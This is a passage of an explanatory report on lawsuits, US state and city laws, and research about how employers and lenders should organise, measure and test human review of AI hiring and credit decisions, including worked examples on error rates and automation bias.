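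These are arguments, not findings. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The evidence is incomplete partly because Workday's customers hold the records that would show whose applications the AI scored and what happened next, and the applicants could not get those records from Workday. Workday points out that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That is weak evidence of equal treatment, since most applications are unsuccessful at any employer. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with and without the AI.

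Workday's first argument depends on what human review involved. If recruiters read the CVs and used the match rating as one piece of information, employers really made the decisions. If recruiters opened only the applications rated "strong", the software largely decided whom they considered. Review may have differed between employers, which helps Workday argue against a single case for everyone. That variation would not protect an employer whose recruiters looked only at top-rated applications, because the employer is responsible for its selection process either way.

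### Are hiring scores like credit reports?

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are suing the hiring software company Eightfold under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which does not require them to prove discrimination. The act regulates credit bureaus and other companies that compile reports about people for lenders, employers and others. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining such a report. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy so that the applicant can dispute any mistakes.

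The applicants allege that Eightfold secretly compiled dossiers on them and scored their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). They also allege that it applied labels such as "team player" and "introvert" before any human saw the applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The outcome is likely to depend on whether Eightfold supplies reports about people or only a tool that employers use to analyse their own applicants, which resembles the spreadsheet question in the Workday case.

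The applicants filed the suit in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and Eightfold moved it to federal court on 2 March, according to AI CERTs. The case was still pending on 1 October, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described it as a test of whether AI scores count as consumer reports. None of the allegations has been proven.

If the applicants win, people could see some AI assessments before losing a job because of them. If a CV parser had missed six years of a candidate's work, the candidate could then point out the error, as a borrower can dispute a payment wrongly recorded as missed. Inferred traits, such as an "introvert" label, would still be hard to correct.

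### What states and cities require

State and city rules differ on whether they cover an AI tool when a human makes the decision. The table's entries for laws outside California are based on Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

| Rule | Date | Main requirement | Effect of human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Automated-decision duties start 1 January 2027 | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out | Real involvement takes a tool outside the duties |
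| California employment regulations | In force since 1 October 2025 | No unlawful discrimination through automated systems; records kept for four years | No exemption; tools that only help a person decide are covered |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Signed 14 May 2026 | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Mills) | Not part of Mills's account |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Employers can't use AI as a defence since 1 October 2026; fuller notices from 1 October 2027 | Liability for discrimination; notice of the tool's purpose and data | No exemption if the output meaningfully alters the decision |
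| Illinois, HB 3773 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No AI use that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions | No general exemption |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since 5 July 2023 | Annual independent bias audit and advance notice to candidates | Tools that do not substantially assist or replace human discretion are exempt |

California's privacy regulations define human involvement in the most detail. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European standard from the Uber case. The regulations cover both lending and employment, but California's privacy act exempts personal information governed by the federal financial privacy law, so much of a typical consumer loan file is probably exempt.

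The California legislature also passed SB 947, a bill to stop employers from dismissing or disciplining workers on the basis of AI alone. Mills reported on 1 October that it was awaiting the governor's signature.

Colorado's requirements are less clear. SB 26-189 replaced a 2024 act that covered both hiring and lending and let people appeal some decisions to a human. "Reasonable care" was the central duty of the older act, so Mills's description does not establish that the new act imposes the same duty on employers and lenders.

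Under Connecticut's law, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by arguing that the software made the decision. The state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, but testing does not guarantee protection. Employers that must notify the state of large layoffs also have to disclose whether the layoffs relate to AI or other technological change.

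New York City requires employers to publish bias audits. An audit of overall selection rates can miss discrimination within particular jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for office jobs. The software selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women for warehouse jobs, and 20% of the men and 30% of the women for office jobs. Both groups have an overall selection rate of 25%, although women are at a disadvantage for warehouse jobs and men for office jobs. Sellers cites Stanford University research that found tools can pass an audit in aggregate while still systematically screening people out.

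The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The city agency had misrouted complaints and checked published audits only superficially. It has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 for each repeat violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, but the fines do little to deter an employer that doesn't expect an inspection.

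### How an exemption can reward nominal review

A law that exempts tools that don't "substantially" replace human judgement gives employers a reason to add a human reviewer, but little reason to make the review thorough. A recruiter could spend ten seconds on each of 500 applications and finish in about 83 minutes. The employer could then claim that, because a person had considered every application, it needed neither a bias audit nor a notice to candidates.

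Under New York City's rules, the exemption also depends on how much weight the employer gives the score. The law covers a tool if its score counts for more than any other criterion. Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to the score, 40% to the recruiter's impression and 20% to experience. The tool might fall outside the law even if recruiters always see the score before forming their impression. The score would then also influence the decision through that impression, but the employer's formula would count only the score's own 40%.

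A ten-second glance should fail California's test, because the reviewer must also analyse other information. But the business is the first to decide whether its reviewers meet the standard. An applicant who receives no notice may not know there was an AI score to ask about.

Connecticut's test makes it harder to use a human reviewer as an excuse, because it depends on whether the AI's output meaningfully altered the outcome. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often disagreed with the AI, but it still shifted their preference from women to men. An employer with similar results could show many overrides even though the tool changed who got the jobs. Proving this would require comparing those decisions with ones made without the AI.

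There is little direct evidence that employers add nominal reviewers to escape these laws. An employer that considers itself exempt in New York publishes no audit, so outsiders can't easily distinguish it from one that is breaking the law. The case of the Polish employment service shows that nominal review happens, but not that a legal exemption causes it. In a survey by the CV-writing company MyPerfectResume, cited by Sellers, half of the employers said their tools automatically rejected up to 50% of applications before any human review, which suggests that many employers don't add even a nominal reviewer.

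### Federal pressure on state laws

Executive Order 14281 also directed the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability, and to act accordingly. This could affect rules such as the Illinois ban on AI with a discriminatory effect. A second order, in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name.

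An executive order can't repeal a state law. The federal government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, or Congress would have to pass an act that overrides it. Until then, a company that screens applicants in Chicago has to comply with Illinois law even if the EEOC would not investigate the same tool.

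## How should human review be organised and tested?

European and American laws leave employers and lenders to decide most practical details of human review, such as which cases a person looks at, what she sees first and who checks her work. These details can determine whether review removes errors or adds them, so an organisation needs to test its reviewers as well as its software.

### Which cases should a person review?

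Suppose a lender's model handles 1,000 applications a month and recommends refusing 300, while an employer's software handles 1,000 job applications and recommends rejecting 940. An ordinary review takes three minutes. An appeal takes 15 minutes because the reviewer must also read what the applicant sends. Of the rejected applicants, 5% appeal.

| Cases reviewed | Time for the lender | Time for the employer | Main blind spot |
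|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 50 hours | 50 hours | Tired reviewers miss errors and overturn correct recommendations |
| Only refusals | 15 hours | 47 hours | Mistaken approvals, such as loans people can't afford |
| Only cases near the cut-off | 10 hours for 200 cases | 5 hours for 100 cases | Large errors that put a good applicant far below the cut-off |
| Only appeals and a random sample of 50 | About 6 hours | About 14 hours | People who don't appeal, and rare errors |

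Reviewing only refusals saves the employer almost no time, because its software rejects nearly everyone and interviewers will meet the rest anyway. It saves the lender a lot of time, but the reviewers can then only change refusals to approvals, and nobody would notice if the model were too lenient with one group of applicants.

Reviewing only cases near the cut-off makes good use of limited time, but it misses the largest errors. If a parser fails to extract six years of a candidate's experience, she may rank 700th, too far below the cut-off for anyone to review her case. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring advice, uses the term "omission error" for a problem that people miss because the software failed to detect it.

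A random sample helps to find errors that the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews in a US food assistance programme. When reviewers looked only at cases flagged by AI, 21 jurisdictions met their target, even if the AI flagged every error it could detect. When reviewers combined flagged cases with ordinary review, 25 jurisdictions met the target, even if the AI flagged only 60% of those errors. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions, but ordinary review of loan decisions can also find kinds of error that the AI can't detect.

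Random sampling can miss rare faults. If a fault affects five applications in 1,000, a random sample of 50 has less than a one in four chance of including any of them. The EDPS warns that sampling usually comes after the decision, when the harm may already have happened. It advises organisations to sample more heavily where the risk is high or the system is uncertain, and to make sure the sample covers different groups.

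Applicants want more than a right to appeal. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), people compared descriptions of hiring processes. They were about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a person decided after AI suggestions than if AI decided alone. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% had almost the same effect, and a right to appeal had a smaller one. However, the respondents saw only descriptions, so an employer could win the same approval with a reviewer who confirms every AI suggestion.

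For many lenders, the best arrangement is probably to review cases near the cut-off, all appeals, and a random sample of clear approvals and refusals. In the example this takes about 16 hours instead of 50. An employer could do the same with candidates ranked around the cut-off and a sample from further down. In both cases software would still make most rejections, so in the EU the lender or employer would need one of the exceptions to the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions.

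### Hits and false alarms

Choosing the right cases is only useful if reviewers can tell which recommendations are wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat this as signal detection, the task of picking out a few signals from a lot of noise, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Overturning a wrong recommendation counts as a hit, and overturning a right one counts as a false alarm.

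Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, meaning that a careful look at the full file would reverse them. If reviewers catch 60% of these, or 30, the net effect depends on how many of the 950 correct recommendations they also overturn.

| | No review | 10% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations left in place | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 0 | 95 | 19 |
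| Total errors | 50 | 115 | 39 |
| Share of recommendations overridden | 0% | 12.5% | 4.9% |

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, review more than doubles the number of errors, even though the reviewers catch most of the software's mistakes. These reviewers also look more diligent than their colleagues because they override the software more than twice as often. Review leaves the number of errors unchanged at 30 false alarms, a rate of 30/950, or about 3.2%.

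If 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong, there are 19 right ones for every wrong one. Review then reduces errors only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If only 1% were wrong, they would have to be more than 99 times as likely. Review therefore becomes harder to justify as the software improves, unless reviewers have new information about the applicant.

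At three minutes a case, the review takes 50 hours. With 2% false alarms it removes 11 errors, so removing each one takes about four and a half hours, or roughly €180 if a reviewer's time costs €40 an hour. That is a small expense for a decision about a mortgage or a job, but far too much for a €150 purchase in instalments.

Managers might respond to missed errors by urging reviewers to be more critical. This may make reviewers object more readily without making them better at telling correct decisions from incorrect ones. If hits rose from 60% to 75% and false alarms from 2% to 5%, there would be 60 errors in total, more than with no review. To improve both figures, reviewers need better evidence or more skill.

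Some errors are also more harmful than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of work, half of which was flawed. Giving them a detailed record of the steps behind the work cut their misses from 1.4% to zero, but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 items, that means seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The record would therefore be worth adding only if a miss were at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. People may react differently, but a lender can make the same calculation for its own reviewers.

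When an organisation makes its software stricter, the errors that remain may be the hardest for people to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth and Howard, 2026) reports a study in which 801 people reviewed pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly matched. Reviewers caught some of the false matches, but did worse on those that had passed stricter security settings, presumably because the faces looked more alike. A lender that checks selfies against identity cards shouldn't expect its staff to catch the same share of errors after it makes the software stricter.

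### Judging before seeing the score

A common proposal is that reviewers form their own view before seeing the software's. Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested this with 122 people, mostly students, who chose a sales manager from six applicants in each of five rounds. Some saw an automated ranking before they listened to the applicants' recordings, some saw it after making a first choice, and some saw none.

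People who judged the applicants before seeing the ranking were more satisfied with their decisions, and gained more confidence in their ability to select staff, than people who saw the ranking first. They didn't choose significantly better applicants, and seeing the ranking first didn't save a significant amount of time. But the ranking was always right, and by the last two rounds almost everyone picked a top applicant. The experiment therefore can't show whether judging first helps people resist a wrong ranking.

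Evidence from other fields is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which techniques of this kind worked better than explanations in one-off decisions. It also summarises an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such techniques failed.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts who had already made their own estimate moved it about halfway towards the AI's, and that the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. An underwriter who moved halfway would change a 10% estimate of default risk to 15% after seeing the model's 20%. Moving halfway makes sense if the person and the model are about equally accurate, but the final estimate still includes half of any error in the model's.

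The more important use of a recorded first judgement is probably to show what the reviewer would have decided without the software. The organisation can then measure how far the software changes her decisions and in whose favour. For tasks that aren't urgent, the EDPS recommends collecting such judgements to detect automation bias.

Reviewers should also be free to postpone a judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for correct answers made them more willing, but still less so than people without advice. A review screen that offers only "accept" and "override" makes the problem worse. A third button for requesting a payslip or a call to the applicant would help some reviewers get the new information that makes an override worthwhile.

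### What reviewers see and what they write down

Hiding names, photographs and gender, as Jobindex does, makes it harder for reviewers to act on prejudice. It also makes it harder for them to notice bias in the software. An organisation that hides protected characteristics therefore needs someone else, with lawful access to that data, to compare the results for different groups.

A written list of grounds for overriding a score can help reviewers separate evidence from impressions. The list would cover facts the score doesn't include, such as a corrected credit record or work experience the parser missed, with an "other" category for unforeseen cases. None of the experiments described here tested such lists, so the case for them rests on reasoning about when an override is useful.

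Reviewers should record the fact that decided the case, whether they accept or override the software's recommendation. If only overrides need a written reason, accepting becomes the easier way to finish a file. Reviewers should also write the reason themselves, because the software's explanation is a poor substitute. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) covers five hiring experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees. Incorrect advice led to worse decisions, and explaining the advice with heatmaps or charts did not reduce this effect.

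### Time, training and authority

The EDPS bases much of its advice on four conditions set out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024). Reviewers need a technical means to intervene, the information to judge the system's output, the freedom to depart from it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they want to reduce the risk to the people affected.

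The EDPS illustrates the last condition with Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets for how many they issued, and many processed them without a proper review. A bank that pays underwriters by the file, or an employer that judges recruiters mainly by how fast they fill vacancies, creates the same incentive to rush reviews.

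How long a review takes depends on what the reviewer has to decide. Checking that software copied an income figure correctly may take seconds, while judging whether a freelancer's income is stable takes much longer. An organisation could time a few careful reviewers on typical files and base everyone's workload on the results, rather than dividing the number of files by the number of staff it already has.

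Training should include examples of the system's failures. In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants with the help of an imperfect AI system. Participants who were warned about possible errors checked the information more thoroughly, but those who were reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. A warning is easy to give, but Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training as inconsistent across studies, so an employer should test whether its own course works.

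Authority to override the system does little by itself, as Green argues, but without it, reviewers' time and training are wasted. The EDPS adds that reviewers must not fear punishment for overriding. A lender could judge an underwriter by the evidence she had when she approved a loan rather than blame her for every default, since some sensible loans fail.

Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they never found out. Repayment and performance records arrive slowly, so a colleague's second opinion on a few files each week would give reviewers faster, though less certain, feedback.

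### Three layers of oversight for an interview tool

Even excellent reviewers can't find every kind of error by checking cases one at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. In each layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene.

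In one hiring example, software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which can lower the score. The errors get worse if the applicant's first language isn't English.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality, transcription errors and accents in each interview | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
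| Systemic | Technician | Changes in the scores of different groups over time | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment | Stop the scoring and suggest a remedy |

The layers depend on each other. A manager who sees one score of 61 can't know that non-native speakers score eight points lower on average. The technician can see that gap but can't tell what caused it until managers report that the transcripts are garbled. A lender could divide the work similarly. An underwriter would check whether the software had read a payslip correctly, analysts would compare refusals and defaults across groups, and a compliance officer would decide whether a disparity broke the law.

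An employer would also need to fix some weaknesses in the example. It leaves interventions to the overseers' discretion, so nobody knows how large a gap should stop the scoring. The hiring manager has to fill the post quickly but also look for reasons to slow down. Her warning tool can only estimate transcription errors, because an exact count requires a correct transcript. She should therefore listen to some recordings even when there is no warning. Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. A written rule, such as "if the gap exceeds five points for two weeks, the technician stops the scoring", would remove much of that risk.

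### Recruiters who felt in control

Human review can become a formality without anyone intending it. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI. Most believed that they alone controlled hiring decisions, yet they used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, to filter applications and to summarise interviews.

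One recruiter said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control, because she was responsible and the agent followed her instructions. Another saw no need to double-check the people her filter had removed. A third put AI summaries of interviews in candidates' files for hiring managers, and said people seldom went back to the transcripts.

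Each of these tasks seems minor, which is why the recruiters didn't think of them as decisions. But if a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the manager can read it carefully and still reject the candidate for lacking something she has. To catch such omissions, the manager would have to compare some summaries with the original recordings, because more time or authority wouldn't reveal what a summary left out.

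The scoring guide can be wrong too. A recruitment director told the researchers that his team had ranked candidates inappropriately because they used an AI-written guide without noticing that its seventh item didn't belong. An hour spent checking the guide before the interviews would have prevented this error for every candidate.

Some junior recruiters also worried about whether they could do their jobs without ChatGPT. A reviewer who has never assessed a CV unaided has little basis for disagreeing with software. The interviews also show that a reviewer's feeling of control is poor evidence that she has it. They can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers contacted 560 people to find most of the 22 interviewees and relied on what the interviewees remembered.

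### Testing the reviewers

*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* found a similar gap between what recruiters said and what they did in an experiment. They said they trusted a human expert more, but still relied on an algorithm's inconsistent recommendation. An organisation therefore has to measure how its reviewers behave.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with practical trials. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that reviewers have had training and can stop the system, but those reviewers might still accept every wrong output. A trial shows whether they catch errors, but it takes expertise and time, and its results may not apply to a different job or loan product. A sensible compromise is to use the checklist for everyone and run trials where mistakes do the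 most harm.

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. The EDPS describes how airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious threats into X-ray images and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A lender could use old or invented files, some with wrong recommendations and some with right ones, and make sure they never affect a real applicant. It needs both kinds to measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations and how often they mistakenly reject right ones.

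Small trials give only rough estimates. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If she overturns four of 200 correct recommendations, her false alarm rate could be between about 0.6% and 5%, too wide a range to tell whether she does more good than harm in the earlier example. To measure a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, the lender would need about 750 correct recommendations, so it should combine results from several reviewers or several months.

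When reviewers miss a planted error, the framework by Gaube and colleagues helps explain why. The necessary information may not have been on the screen, or the reviewer may have overlooked it, misunderstood it or felt unable to act on it. More training would help if the reviewer misunderstood the information, but not if a payslip was missing.

A second reviewer can both test the review and improve it. The second reviewer should judge independently, without seeing the first reviewer's answer. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which two-person crews who decided together were just as prone to automation bias as individuals.

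Suppose the reviewers with 10% false alarms send only their 125 overrides to an independent second reader of equal ability, and an override stands only if both agree. If the two readers' mistakes are unrelated, 18 of the 30 correct overrides survive, but only about 10 of the 95 false alarms do. Total errors fall from 115 to about 42, and the second reading adds roughly six hours of work. In practice, some files will mislead both readers, so the gain would be smaller. The second reading also mustn't discourage reviewers from overriding at all.

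Organisations should then compare override rates across groups. Suppose the lender that refuses 28% of one group and 37% of another has reviewers who overturn 10% of the refusals in the first group and 4% in the second. The refusal rates fall to 25.2% and 35.5%, so both groups benefit, but the second group's rate rises from 1.32 to 1.41 times the first's. The lender would need to find out whether the first group had better grounds for an override or only got more attention from reviewers.

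Organisations can also check overrides against outcomes, though this takes longer. If a lender needs an 83% chance of repayment to break even, but only 78% of a large number of loans approved against the software's advice are repaid, its underwriters are overriding too many refusals. An employer can compare candidates whom recruiters hired against the software's advice with its other hires, looking at how long they stay and how well they perform.

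None of these tests shows what would have happened without the AI. To find out, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends randomly assigning reviewers to work alone, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and reasons linked to evidence. The employer can then compare decision quality, time and corrections, and check whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups than for others.

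### Signs that review is failing

An organisation can find many warning signs in its ordinary records:

- Reviewers agree with the software more often than its accuracy allows. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 0.5%, they can't be catching more than one error in ten.
- They spend the same 40 seconds on a salaried applicant and on a freelancer with three sources of income.
- They almost never request a document or contact an applicant.
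- Their overrides mostly help one group, or people who write persuasive appeals.
- Two reviewers with similar files override very different numbers of recommendations.
- Their recorded reasons repeat the software's explanation.

Any of these can have an innocent cause. The software may almost always be right, and a specialist in complex loans will override it more often than a colleague who handles simple ones. Testing reviewers with planted cases can usually show whether the cause is innocent or worrying.

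### When to fix or withdraw the software

When one fault causes many errors, testing the software before use prevents more of them than reviewing individual cases. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations occur because the software misreads foreign diplomas. Repairing the fault removes all 20 every month, with no false alarms. Human review with 2% false alarms removes a net 11 and takes 50 hours each month. Testing on old applications can also reveal gaps between groups that are too small to see in single files.

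Human reviewers help more when the problem lies in an individual's circumstances, such as parental leave or a debt that ends next month. An employer or lender should repeat its tests when it changes the model or the instructions to a language model, or when it starts to attract a different kind of applicant, because old results may no longer apply.

Organisations should abandon some systems rather than repair them again or find better reviewers. The EDPS argues that human oversight can't make a system acceptable if it is scientifically unreliable or conflicts with fundamental rights, and that organisations should reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. If a score has no demonstrated connection with job performance, a reviewer can't correct it, because she can't tell which scores are wrong. Organisations should also withdraw a system if it keeps disadvantaging a group after attempts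 to fix it, or if reviewers make better decisions without it.

An organisation can withdraw a system more easily if it sets the limits for withdrawal before managers have a budget and a reputation to defend. It also needs another way to make decisions as soon as the system is withdrawn. A lender might return to an older scorecard, and an employer might have recruiters read the CVs themselves, which is possible only if they have kept enough practice to do it well.
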